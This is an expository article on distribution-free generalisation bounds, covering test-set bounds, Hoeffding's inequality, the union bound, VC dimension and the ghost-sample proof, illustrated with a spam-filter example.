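# Distribution-free generalisation bounds: what they guarantee when the data distribution and the true labelling are unknown

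## The set-up: a fixed but unknown source of labelled examples

A distribution-free generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on a learned predictor's error rate on new cases, using only quantities that can be computed from the data in hand. The limit holds whatever process generates the data and whatever rule determines the correct answers, provided the examples come independently from a single source that never changes. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, a field between mathematics, statistics and computer science. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in their survey for non-specialists, *Statistical Learning Theory*, the field's founders were motivated partly by the philosophical question of what justifies drawing general conclusions from a limited set of observations.

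A spam filter is a program that reads an email and outputs "spam" or "not spam". Suppose its makers run it on 10,000 emails that people have already sorted by hand, and it gets 200 of them wrong, or 2%. The makers already know the right labels for those emails. They want to know the error rate on mail that has yet to arrive, which can be far from 2%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*, begins with a naive filter that memorises every email its user has marked as spam. Such a filter can be perfect on the mail it memorised, but it catches new spam only when it exactly copies old spam. If 40% of incoming mail is spam in new wording, the filter gets 40% of incoming mail wrong.

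### Notation

Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input (here an email) and y is its label. Examples come from a probability distribution D over such pairs, called the *data distribution*, which determines how often each email turns up and how often that email is labelled "spam". A *sample* S consists of m draws from D that are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw affects another and all come from the same D. For the filter, m = 10,000.

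A *hypothesis* h is a function, with all its settings fixed, that takes an x and returns a label. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of hypotheses from which the learning method may choose. For example, H might contain every filter that gives each English word a score, adds up the scores in an email and blocks the email when the total passes a threshold.

The *true risk* of h is the probability that it errs on a fresh draw from D:

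L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The *empirical risk* is the share of the sample on which it errs:

L_S(h) = (number of examples in S with h(x) ≠ y) / m.

The filter has L_S(h) = 200/10,000 = 0.02. The difference L_D(h) − L_S(h) is the *generalisation gap*. Anyone who holds S can compute L_S(h), but computing L_D(h) requires knowing D, which nobody does. If D were known, there would be nothing to learn, because the best classifier answers "spam" whenever the probability of that label, given the email, is at least one half. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call it a "pretty desperate situation" that we can write down both the goal and its solution but compute neither.

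Because D is a distribution over input-label pairs, the same email may carry different labels on different draws. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf, this happens in practice because people who label mail by hand sometimes make mistakes and because some inputs do not determine the label. For example, if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, anyone who guesses sex from that height alone will be wrong at least 40% of the time. Similarly, if 3% of all mail consists of newsletters that one recipient in three regards as spam, the best possible filter lets them all through and still errs on 1% of mail.

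A simpler set-up assumes a *target labelling*, an unknown function f that gives each input its one correct label. This is the special case in which D, given x, puts probability 1 on the label f(x), so a theorem that holds for every D also holds for every target labelling. Vapnik (1999) mentions this special case in a footnote in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, remarks that the more general set-up makes the results no harder to present.

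### The template and the order of its parts

Most of the theorems in this family fit one template:

> For every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample S, every h in H satisfies L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + a term that can be computed.

Here δ is the *confidence parameter*, the largest probability of failure the user will tolerate (0.05 for the filter). The added term depends on m, δ, how rich H is and, in some bounds, the sample, but never on D. More examples make it smaller, while a richer class or a smaller δ makes it larger.

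The order of the three opening phrases matters. Because "for every D" comes first, the rest of the statement must hold even if an opponent who knows the learning method, the class H and the formula for the added term picks the worst possible D. The opponent must choose D before the sample is drawn. Sutherland (2025), in the university course notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, points out that this is attractive in practice because users control H and the way of scoring errors and can easily observe m, so they can be sure that the bound applies to their problem. Sutherland adds that this is an extremely worst-case way of looking at learning, and that someone who knows more about D may be able to get a better bound.

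The probability is over the draw of the sample. Some of the batches of 10,000 emails that D could produce misrepresent D badly enough for the inequality to fail, and with δ = 0.05 the chance of drawing one of them is at most 5%. Which batches are bad depends on D, which is unknown, so nobody can recognise a bad batch by looking at it.

Because "for every h" comes last, a good batch is one on which the inequality holds for all the filters in H at once. The makers can therefore use a good batch to choose a filter from H, and the inequality will still hold for the one they pick.

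Swapping the last two phrases gives a much weaker statement: for every h, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. Each filter now has its own set of bad batches. Twenty filters could have twenty sets that do not overlap, each with probability 5%, so that every possible sample would mislead the makers about one of the filters. A search for the lowest error count tends to pick a filter whose error rate the sample understates. The weaker statement is enough when the makers fix one filter before they see the sample, since its errors then behave like flips of a biased coin. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, started from the need for the stronger statement. They observed that many applications require judging a whole class of events from the same sample, and that even in very simple cases the observed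 frequencies need not approach the probabilities uniformly over the class.

### Unknown, but fixed

Vapnik describes the source of examples, D, as "fixed but unknown". "Unknown" is a permissive condition, because D need not belong to any particular family of distributions. Classical statistics, by contrast, usually starts from a family, such as the bell curves, and estimates which member produced the data. Here D may put all its weight on a thousand emails or spread it over billions, and it may even assign labels by coin flip.

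"Fixed" means that D does not change between the first example and the last, or in response to the learner, as it would if spammers reworded their messages to get past a filter. The mail that the filter receives in use must also come from D, because L_D(h) is the error rate under D only.

| Condition | Does the bound need it? | For the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examples | Yes | One email in the sample tells nothing about which comes next |
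| One D throughout | Yes | Sample and future mail have the same source |
| A bounded loss | Yes | An error counts 1, a correct answer 0 |
| A class H, or a weighting of its members (a *prior*), chosen before the data | Yes | Nobody adds filters to H after looking at the sample |
| A known shape for D | No | Any mixture of mail will do |
| A low noise level | No | People may disagree about what spam is |
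| Smoothness | No | One changed word may flip the correct label |
| A good predictor in H | No | Every filter in H may be poor |

The user can meet two of the bound's four conditions by choosing a bounded loss and by fixing H or the prior in advance. The other two concern how the examples are generated. Langford treats them as one, that the examples are drawn independently from D, and calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" of the model, on which the strength of every later result depends. Checking the data may show that the assumption is false, for instance when the same message appears in long runs, but no check of a finite sample can prove it true.

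### Why the loss needs a ceiling

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and risk is the average loss. The filter's loss is either 0 or 1, so its risk is its error rate, and no single email can count for more than one error. Some other losses have no upper limit. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) gives as examples the squared and absolute losses, which are standard for predicting quantities, and the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for training classifiers.

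Without a ceiling on the loss, the true risk can exceed any bound computed from the sample. Suppose a program predicts how much money each email will cost the firm that receives it, and always predicts zero. Its loss is the difference between the prediction and the actual cost. Under D, one email in a million is a successful fraud that costs B pounds, and the rest cost nothing. A sample of 10,000 emails misses the fraud with probability 0.999999 to the power 10,000, about 99%, and the empirical risk is then exactly zero. The true risk is B/1,000,000 pounds. Since the sample contains no fraud, the term a theorem adds to the empirical risk can't depend on B, so a large enough B makes the true risk exceed the bound. If the loss were capped at 1, the missed fraud could add at most a millionth to the true risk.

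Vapnik states the general result that no inequality of the template's kind is possible for unbounded losses without further information about the loss functions or the distribution. Researchers have tried several kinds. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) traces a line of work that assumes an *envelope*, a single function that has a finite average and lies above the loss of every hypothesis in the class. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, 2013) makes the weaker assumption that the loss raised to some power α > 1 has an average below a limit.

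In Vapnik's version, if the condition holds with a power above 2, very large losses are rare and the empirical risk can approach the true risk quickly. If it holds only with powers below 2, the approach is slow, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the power nears 1. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* instead assumes that each single hypothesis has a bounded loss, typically because the inputs lie in a bounded region. Each of these conditions rules out some distributions, so none of the resulting bounds is fully distribution-free. The filter's count of errors needs no such condition on the distribution.

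### Realisable and agnostic learning

The template compares two risks of the same hypothesis but does not imply that either is small. A filter that errs on half the sample and on half of all future mail satisfies it. Langford therefore lists "Can learning occur for my problem?" as a question that cannot be answered within the model without extra assumptions. A theorem about successful learning must define success, and two definitions are in common use.

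In the *realisable* case, some h in H has a true risk of zero. A learning method succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a hypothesis with a true risk of at most ε, an accuracy that the user chooses. In the *agnostic* case, H need not contain a perfect predictor, or even a decent one. The method succeeds if, with the same probability, it returns a hypothesis whose true risk is within ε of the lowest that any member of H achieves. If the best filter in H errs on 30% of mail and ε is 0.01, a method that returns a filter with 31% errors succeeds. Sutherland explains that this case is called agnostic because the definition applies whether or not a perfect hypothesis exists.

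Agnostic learning also needs more data. Suppose that H contains a million filters, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. In the realisable case, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is about 1,700 emails. The agnostic formula in Sutherland, 2·ln((|H|+1)/δ)/ε², gives about 336,000. Both figures are upper limits on the number needed, but the different dependence on ε is real. Langford traces it to the variance of the error count, which shrinks as the true error rate approaches zero. A filter with a 1% error rate will almost never classify 1,700 emails without an error, whereas distinguishing a filter with a 30% error rate from one with a 31% error rate means comparing two noisy error counts.

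Realisability restricts D, so it does not fit the template, which allows any D. The sample can refute it, if every filter in H makes at least one error, but cannot confirm it. It is also implausible in the spam case, because people disagree about whether newsletters are spam.

### Where the theory came from

The two ways of framing the problem have separate origins. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, at an institute for automation in Moscow, had drafted their main results by July 1966, according to the 2015 reprint of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. They announced the results in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bernoulli's classical theorem had already shown that the frequency of a single event in repeated trials approaches its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave a condition under which this happens for a whole class of events at once, whatever the distribution.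 (For the filter, an event is the set of emails on which one particular h errs.) *In hindsight*, Bottou's (2013) commentary on the 1968 note, stresses that the note's introduction already presents such a uniform law as necessary for building learning algorithms. Leslie Valiant came to the subject from the theory of computation. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) required a learning procedure to work for every target program in a class and for every distribution of examples, "determined arbitrarily by nature", and to finish in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The framework later became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε, although Valiant's definition used a single parameter for both. The model was realisable, since the target belonged to the class. Current definitions,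 including Sutherland's, reserve the limit on running time for "efficient" PAC learning, so the plain term concerns only how many examples a method needs.

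## One classifier fixed in advance

The simplest case of the template has only one hypothesis. The makers of the spam filter finish building it and make no further changes. They then test it on 10,000 labelled emails that they did not use to build it, and it gets 200 wrong. Although they know nothing about D, they can put an upper bound on the filter's true risk, L_D(h).

### Each email is a coin flip

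Running the filter on one email drawn from D is like flipping a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability L_D(h). Because the emails are i.i.d., every flip uses the same coin and no flip affects another.

Two firms that use the filter can have very different data distributions but the same error rate. At one firm, every error might come from a single newsletter that makes up 2% of its mail, while at the other the errors come from a million unrelated messages that together make up 2%. Someone who saw only a tally of right and wrong answers could not tell the firms apart, because the distribution of the tally depends on D only through the error rate, a single number between 0 and 1.

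Write p for that number, L_D(h). The count of errors among m emails then follows the *binomial distribution*, the one that governs the number of heads in m flips of a coin. The probability of k errors or fewer, called the *tail*, is

B(k; m, p) = Σ C(m, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m−j), summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m emails are the wrong ones.

### Inverting the tail

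The makers don't know p, but they can try out values. If p were 2%, a sample of 10,000 emails would produce 200 errors or fewer about 52% of the time. If p were 2.1%, that would happen about 26% of the time, and if p were 2.5%, less than once in a thousand samples. The tail always shrinks as p grows, so there is a largest p at which a count this low still has a probability of at least δ. The makers take that p as their upper limit. Langford calls the operation *binomial tail inversion*:

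p̄(k, m, δ) = the largest p for which B(k; m, p) ≥ δ.

For 200 errors in 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 2.25%. The theorem that justifies it is the *test-set bound*:

> For every distribution D, every hypothesis h fixed before the draw and every δ between 0 and 1, L_D(h) ≤ p̄(k, m, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m examples, where k is the number of errors h makes on them.

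The proof is short, and *The Simplest model of Generalization*, a set of lecture slides, calls it the "World's easiest proof". For a fixed true p, a count k is "low" if B(k; m, p) is below δ. If the observed count is not low, B(k; m, p) is at least δ. The makers' limit is the largest value of p for which this is true, so it is at least the true p and the inequality holds. The inequality can therefore fail only when the count is low. The low counts run from 0 to some highest low count κ, so the chance of getting one is B(κ; m, p), which is below δ because κ is itself low. The argument works for every p, so the makers need not know the value that D gives. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, thought Langford's own version closer to an intuition than a proof and wrote the steps out formally.

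Without assumptions about D, the makers can barely lower this limit. Suppose they lowered it for 200 errors from 2.25% to 2.2%. Fewer errors should never give a higher limit, so they would also have to use 2.2% or less for every smaller count. A filter with a true error rate of 2.22% makes 200 errors or fewer in about 7% of samples. The new limits would be too low in all of those samples, which is more than the 5% the makers agreed to.

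The bound can fail less often than δ allows, though, because error counts are whole numbers. A filter with a true error rate of 2% makes no errors on 100 test emails about 13% of the time. Because this is more than the 5% chance of failure that the makers allowed, even zero errors does not count as "low", and the bound cannot fail for this filter. Langford's remark that the bound fails exactly a δ portion of the time therefore applies only to classifiers with a large enough true error.

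Clopper and Pearson worked out this limit in 1934, in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, which gives upper and lower limits for an unknown proportion and charts for reading them off. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), theirs is by far the most widely used exact interval, and some regulators insist on exact intervals because the true confidence never drops below the stated level. The same paper warns that this guarantee makes the intervals wider than they need to be, because the true confidence can exceed the stated level, as it does in the 100-email example.

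The argument applies to any yes-or-no test on independent draws, not just to email or classifiers. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025), the test is whether a system leaves a region that engineers have computed for it. The method draws fresh scenarios, counts the violations and inverts the same binomial tail.

### Hoeffding's simpler form

Inverting a tail takes a computer. A formula that needs only a pocket calculator comes from Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

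L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For the spam filter, the added term is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.0122, and the limit is 3.2%. This is much looser than 2.25%, but the formula makes it easy to see how the limit depends on m and δ, and its proof shows where the unknown p drops out.

The proof uses the *exponential-moment method*. Let Z_i be 1 if the filter errs on email i and 0 if it doesn't. Then L_S is the average of the Z_i, and each Z_i has mean p. We want to show that L_S falls below p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²).

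The method starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has mean A reaches the value t with probability at most A/t, since otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above A. Pick any λ > 0. The sample understates p by at least ε exactly when e^(λ·Σ(p − Z_i)) reaches e^(λmε), so Markov's inequality gives

P[p − L_S ≥ ε] ≤ E[ e^(λ·Σ(p − Z_i)) ] / e^(λmε),

where E stands for the mean. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the emails are independent, the mean of that product equals the product of the means. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, stresses that without independence the proof breaks down at this point. All m factors are equal, and each is

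E[ e^(λ(p − Z)) ] = e^(λp) · (1 − p + p·e^(−λ)).

It remains to get rid of p. Let φ(λ) be the logarithm of this factor. Both φ and its slope are zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = p·e^(−λ) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λ)) is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever q is, q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, so Taylor's theorem gives φ(λ) ≤ λ²/8. Putting this back,

P[p − L_S ≥ ε] ≤ e^( m(λ²/8 − λε) ).

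The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

The makers can use the same inequality to calculate how many emails to collect. To keep the added term down to one percentage point at δ = 0.05, they need ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 emails, and for half a point they need four times as many. The added term is much less sensitive to δ, which enters through a logarithm. With 10,000 emails, cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the added term only from 1.2 to 2.6 points.

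Hoeffding's inequality also covers losses that are not simply right or wrong, as long as they stay between 0 and 1. The makers might, for instance, count an email placed in an "unsure" folder as half an error. The coin-flip argument does not apply directly to such a loss, but the bound on φ holds for any variable confined to an interval of length 1. The bound can be very loose when the losses vary little. In Seldin's extreme case, the variable always equals one half, so the sample average is exactly right after a single draw, yet the formula adds the same margin as it would for any other loss. Inequalities that take the variance into account, such as Bernstein's, do better there. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved on Hoeffding's results for the general problem of bounded sums until 1995, when Talagrand inserted factors that the original had left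 out.

### Why few errors help so much

If h makes no errors on the sample, the inversion collapses to one line. A filter with true error rate p gets all m emails right with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). Setting e^(−pm) equal to δ gives the zero-error form:

L_D(h) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

Since ln 20 is about 3, the limit at δ = 0.05 is about 3/m. So, with 95% confidence, a filter that makes no errors on 300 emails has a true error rate of at most about 1%. Hoeffding's formula gives a limit of 7.1% for the same result.

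The reason, as in the comparison of realisable and agnostic learning, is the variance of the error count. The number of errors in m emails has a standard deviation of √(m·p(1 − p)), so the error rate on the sample typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). For a fixed p, this miss shrinks as 1/√m, which is unavoidable. For example, a filter that errs half the time will typically show an error rate about half a point too high or too low on 10,000 emails. But p(1 − p) shrinks along with p, so at a true error rate of 2% the typical miss on 10,000 emails is only 0.14 points. If p is about 1/m, so that the filter makes one or two errors in the whole sample, the typical miss is also about 1/m.

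Hoeffding's proof discards this information when it replaces q(1 − q) with 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. The result holds for every p, but the margin is the same for a filter with 200 errors in 10,000 as for one with 5,000 errors in 10,000.

Between Hoeffding's formula and the full inversion stands a bound on the binomial tail due to Chernoff. It uses the *KL divergence* between two coins, a measure of how hard it is to mistake one bias for another:

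KL(a‖p) = a·ln(a/p) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

When p exceeds the observed rate k/m, the tail B(k; m, p) is at most e^(−m·KL(k/m‖p)). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, either p is no larger than L_S(h) or KL(L_S(h)‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/m. There is no neat formula for the largest such p, but a few rounds of trial and error find it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do machine-learning research, describes the resulting interval as a relaxation of Clopper and Pearson's. Replacing the divergence by the smaller quantity 2(p − L_S)² brings back Hoeffding's formula. A different replacement, which Seldin calls the refined Pinsker inequality, gives

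L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( 2·L_S(h)·ln(1/δ) / m ) + 2·ln(1/δ) / m.

When L_S stays at a fixed level above zero, the square-root term dominates and the gap shrinks as 1/√m. When L_S is zero, only the 1/m term remains, and it is twice as large as in the zero-error form.

| Upper limit on L_D(h), δ = 0.05 | 200 errors in 10,000 | 38 errors in 100 | No errors in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tail inversion | 2.25% | 47% | 1.0% |
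| KL form | 2.36% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Formula with two added terms | 2.41% | 59% | 2.0% |
| Hoeffding | 3.22% | 50% | 7.1% |

The example of 38 errors in 100 comes from Langford, whose classifier is a weather forecaster that predicts "no rain" every day for 100 days. Langford applies the same technique to the other tail to get a lower limit as well as an upper one, splitting δ = 0.1 into 0.05 for each side. The square-root formula gives the interval [0.26, 0.50], and the exact calculation gives [0.30, 0.47]. Only the exact interval rules out a true error rate of one half, which is no better than a coin toss. At error rates this high, the KL form gains almost nothing over Hoeffding and the formula with two added terms is worse than either, because their gains come at low error rates.

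### The two-sigma rule

Instead of using these formulas, many people who report test results compute the error rate and its estimated standard deviation from the test set, then report the interval two standard deviations either side of the error rate. This treats the error rate as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples and moderate error rates. For the spam filter's 200 errors in 10,000, both this two-sigma rule and the exact calculation give an interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%.

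The two-sigma rule is unreliable when there are few test errors. Langford compared its intervals with the exact ones on standard data sets with discrete features from the UCI machine-learning repository. For each data set, Langford trained a decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of tests to the input) on one part of the data and tested it on the other. The exact upper limits used δ = 0.025 to match the two-sigma rule's failure rate on each side. Some of the two-sigma intervals extended below 0 or above 1. When the tree made no test errors, the estimated standard deviation was zero, so the two-sigma interval contained only the value 0. The exact intervals always stayed between 0 and 1 and always had a width greater than zero.

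Langford considers the false optimism much the worse fault. For example, a filter with a true error rate of 1% makes no errors on 100 test emails in about 37% of samples, and the two-sigma rule then gives an error rate of 0 with no margin of error. Both faults appear when a filter makes one error in 50, where the two-sigma interval runs from −2% to 6% and the exact one from just above 0 to nearly 11%. Langford calls the rule "a relic of times when computational effort was expensive" and urges researchers to report the test-set bound instead.

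### Fixed before the test examples

Every calculation so far has treated the errors as flips of a coin with bias L_D(h). This is valid only if the test examples are sampled i.i.d. and h was chosen without knowledge of them. Langford describes the bound as a game between a learner, who wants to show that learning has occurred, and a verifier, who wants to be convinced. The learner commits to a classifier before the test examples arrive, and the verifier then counts the errors and computes the limit.

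The condition does not restrict how the learner arrived at h. The makers may have written the filter by hand or trained it on mail from another country, and it may have three adjustable settings or a billion. Two such filters that each make 200 errors on 10,000 fresh emails get the same limit, because neither the number of settings nor the class H appears in the theorem.

Usually the makers meet the condition by setting aside some of their sorted emails before they start. Those emails can't then help to train the filter, and Seldin uses two extremes to show the tradeoff. With a single email set aside, the measured error rate is either 0% or 100%. With all but one set aside, the measurement is excellent, but the filter has learned from just one email and is useless. There is no agreed best split.

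Breaking the condition can make the limit worthless. Take again the filter that memorises spam, on mail of which 40% is spam in new wording, and suppose that its makers test it on the 10,000 emails it has memorised. It makes no errors, so the zero-error form puts its true error rate at no more than 0.03%, when the true figure is 40%. The arithmetic is correct, but the test results were not flips of a coin with bias L_D(h), because the filter had copied its answers from the labels and could not get them wrong. Seldin explains the problem by imagining one of the test emails swapped for another draw from D. A filter fixed in advance stays the same after the swap, but the memorising filter changes because its list of stored messages changes. Less obviously, a filter that the makers picked because it did better than a rival on the test emails may also change, since another 10,000 emails might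 have made them pick the rival.

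## A classifier chosen after seeing the data

When the makers keep the better of two filters because of its score on some emails, that score slightly overstates how good the filter is. With many candidates, the score can be badly wrong. Suppose 1,024 filters each have a fixed label for every possible email, chosen by a fair coin flip. Each has a true risk of 50%. The makers run all of them on the same ten labelled emails. Any one filter gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,024, or about 63%. If the makers pick such a filter and apply the test-set bound to its zero errors in ten, they get an upper limit of 26% on its risk, which is actually 50%.

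The test-set bound still holds for any filter chosen before seeing the data. It fails for the winner because the winner's error count is the lowest of 1,024 counts, which is not distributed like the number of heads in ten flips of one coin.

The filter that memorises its mail is worse still, because its empirical risk is zero on samples of any size, but it still misses spam in new wording. Some methods with zero empirical risk are less bad. Seldin discusses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the most similar example in the sample. Each input in the sample is its own most similar example, so the rule makes no errors there whether it predicts well or badly on new inputs, and the makers learn nothing from its empirical risk.

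### The union bound

The template calls for an inequality that holds for every h in H at once. If H is finite, the makers can get one from Hoeffding's formula and the *union bound*, which is the fact that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. They allow each filter a failure probability of δ/|H|, where |H| is the number of filters. The probability that the formula fails for any of them is then at most |H| times δ/|H|, which is δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

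L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Because the bound covers every filter in H, it covers the one the makers choose, however they choose it. For the 1,024 random guessers and ten emails, the added term is 0.70, so the upper limit on the winner's error rate is 70%, which is correct but too high to be useful.

The limit depends on the number of candidate filters only through its logarithm. The spam filter with 200 errors in 10,000 emails had a Hoeffding limit of 3.2% when the makers fixed it in advance. If they chose it from a million candidates, the limit is 4.9%, and from a billion it is 5.4%. With a million candidates, it takes about 56,000 emails to make the term added to the observed error rate as small as it is for a single fixed filter with 10,000. Dividing δ by the number of candidates works with any bound for a single filter. In the KL form, which exploits the low error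 rate, it gives a limit of 2.9% for a million candidates.

The makers must settle on H before they see the sample, but H may contain filters that they trained on other mail. Seldin points out that validation, the usual way of choosing between trained models, is exactly this case. Suppose the makers train 20 versions on one batch and use a second batch of 10,000 emails to choose between them. The class that matters for the second batch has 20 members, however many settings each version has, and the limit for a winner with 200 errors is 3.7%. (They may also divide δ unequally among the candidates, which leads towards the PAC-Bayes bounds of the next section.)

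The union bound is loose when filters resemble each other. Two filters that differ only in how they treat one rare word fail on nearly the same batches, but the sum counts those batches twice. If H is infinite, ln|H| is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. For example, H is infinite if it contains every filter that gives each word a real-number score.

### Counting patterns of labels

Even an infinite set of filters can label 10,000 emails in only finitely many ways. For example, a filter might block an email when its share of capital letters exceeds some threshold t, which can take infinitely many values. If the makers line up the emails from the lowest share of capitals to the highest, every such filter blocks the emails from some point onwards and lets the rest through, so there are at most 10,001 different results. Seldin explains that only these results matter because, when two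 filters label the whole sample alike, the sample gives no basis for choosing between them, so that choice adds no bias.

The *growth function* G(m) is the largest number of different label patterns that H can produce on a single set of m inputs. For the capital-letter filters it is m + 1. It cannot exceed 2^m, the number of possible patterns. H *shatters* a set of m inputs if it produces all 2^m patterns on that set. The *VC dimension* d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, and it is infinite if H shatters sets of every size.

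The capital-letter filters have d = 1. They can label a single email either way, but given two emails they cannot block the one with fewer capitals and let through the one with more. Proving that a class has VC dimension d requires finding one set of d inputs that it shatters and showing that it shatters no set of d + 1. Another class of filters assigns scores to 100 words, adds up the scores in an email and compares the total with a threshold. These filters shatter a set made up of an empty email and 100 emails that each contain a different one of the words, because the threshold can be chosen to give the empty email either label, and each word's score can then be chosen to give its email either label. They shatter no set of 102 emails, so d = 101.

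Here the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable settings, but this is not always so. The class of classifiers on the real numbers that answer "yes" when sin(tx) is positive has only one setting, t, but its VC dimension is infinite. The class of all memorisers also has infinite VC dimension, since a memoriser can reproduce any labels.

Once m exceeds d, the growth function stops doubling with each new input and grows much more slowly. This is *Sauer's lemma*, which several people proved independently around 1970, including Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The proof goes by induction. Let B(n, d) be the largest possible number of patterns on n emails when the class shatters no d + 1 of them. Set the last email aside and look at the patterns on the other n − 1, of which there are at most B(n − 1, d). Some of these occur twice in the full list, once with each label for the last email. The patterns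 that occur twice cannot shatter any d of the n − 1 emails, because together with the last email those would make d + 1 shattered emails. So at most B(n − 1, d − 1) patterns occur twice, and

B(n, d) ≤ B(n − 1, d) + B(n − 1, d − 1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, and the result is a sum of its entries:

G(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d, when m ≥ d,

where e is 2.718…. For the hundred-word filters and 20,000 emails, the last expression is a number with 276 digits. The number of all possible patterns has 6,021.

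### A second sample that nobody draws

G(m) cannot directly replace |H| in the union bound, because the inequality compares L_S(h) with L_D(h), and L_D(h) depends on how h treats all mail, including mail outside the sample. Two filters that agree on all 10,000 emails may have very different true risks, so there is no finite list of cases to add up. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this with a second sample S′, also of m emails from D, that exists only in the proof. Later authors named it the *ghost sample*. Seldin gives the proof as follows.

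The first step replaces the true risk by the error rate on the ghost sample. Suppose S is a bad batch, so that the true risk of some filter exceeds its empirical risk by ε or more. Pick one such filter, h. The ghost sample had no part in the picking, so relative to S′ the filter is fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least one half, the error rate of h on S′ is no more than ε/2 below L_D(h). (This requires mε² to be at least about 1.4, and for smaller values the final bound exceeds 1 and is trivially true.) In that case h does worse on S′ than on S by at least ε/2. So whenever S is bad, there is at least an even chance that the two samples disagree noticeably about some filter:

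P[ some h has L_D(h) − L_S(h) ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 · P[ some h has L_S′(h) − L_S(h) ≥ ε/2 ].

The right-hand side involves only 2m emails. This step is called *symmetrisation*, because the two samples now play matching roles.

D still determines which 2m emails we draw, and the second step deals with this. The emails are independent draws from the same D, so every way of dividing them into two halves is equally likely. We can therefore imagine drawing all 2m into one pile, shuffling it, and dealing m emails to S and m to S′. **This step needs i.i.d. data**, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needed only independence. If spam had changed between the first email and the last, the shuffle would alter the probabilities and the argument would fail.

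Once the pile is fixed, the only randomness left is the shuffle, and the chance that a shuffle deals a particular hand does not depend on D. Any bound that holds for every possible pile therefore also holds on average over the piles that D produces, whatever D is.

On a fixed pile, take one filter. It makes a certain number of errors on the 2m emails, and the shuffle deals those errors out between the halves. For the error rates of the halves to differ by ε/2, the rate in S must fall ε/4 below that of the whole pile. Hoeffding's inequality also covers dealing without replacement and limits the chance of this to e^(−2m(ε/4)²), which is e^(−mε²/8). Filters that label the whole pile alike make the same errors on it, so there are at most G(2m) different cases, and the union bound is available again. The probability that any filter shows such a difference is at most G(2m)·e^(−mε²/8). Doubling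 this for the first step, setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives the theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( 8·ln(2·G(2m)/δ) / m ).

Together with Sauer's lemma, the added term is at most

√( (8d·ln(2em/d) + 8·ln(2/δ)) / m ).

Every quantity in the bound is known before the first email arrives. But as von Luxburg and Schölkopf note, the VC dimension does not depend on the distribution D, so the bound is often loose.

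### How large the added term is

For the hundred-word filters, with d = 101, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.71. A filter that makes 200 errors on the 10,000 emails then has an error rate bound of 73%, which is vacuous because a coin toss has an error rate of 50%. With a million emails, the term falls to 0.09.

Much of the trouble comes from the constants. Leboeuf and colleagues quote a sharper version due to Vapnik, in which the added term is

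1/m + √( (ln(4·G(2m)) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

Without the 8, the term drops to 0.25 at 10,000 emails, which is still poor but no longer vacuous. A crude calculation does nearly as well. If a computer stores each of the filter's 101 settings in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^3,232 members, so the plain union bound applies.

| Added term, hundred-word filters, δ = 0.05 | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
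| VC bound from the proof above | 0.71 | 0.094 |
| Vapnik's sharper version | 0.25 | 0.033 |
| Union bound over 32-bit settings | 0.33 | 0.033 |

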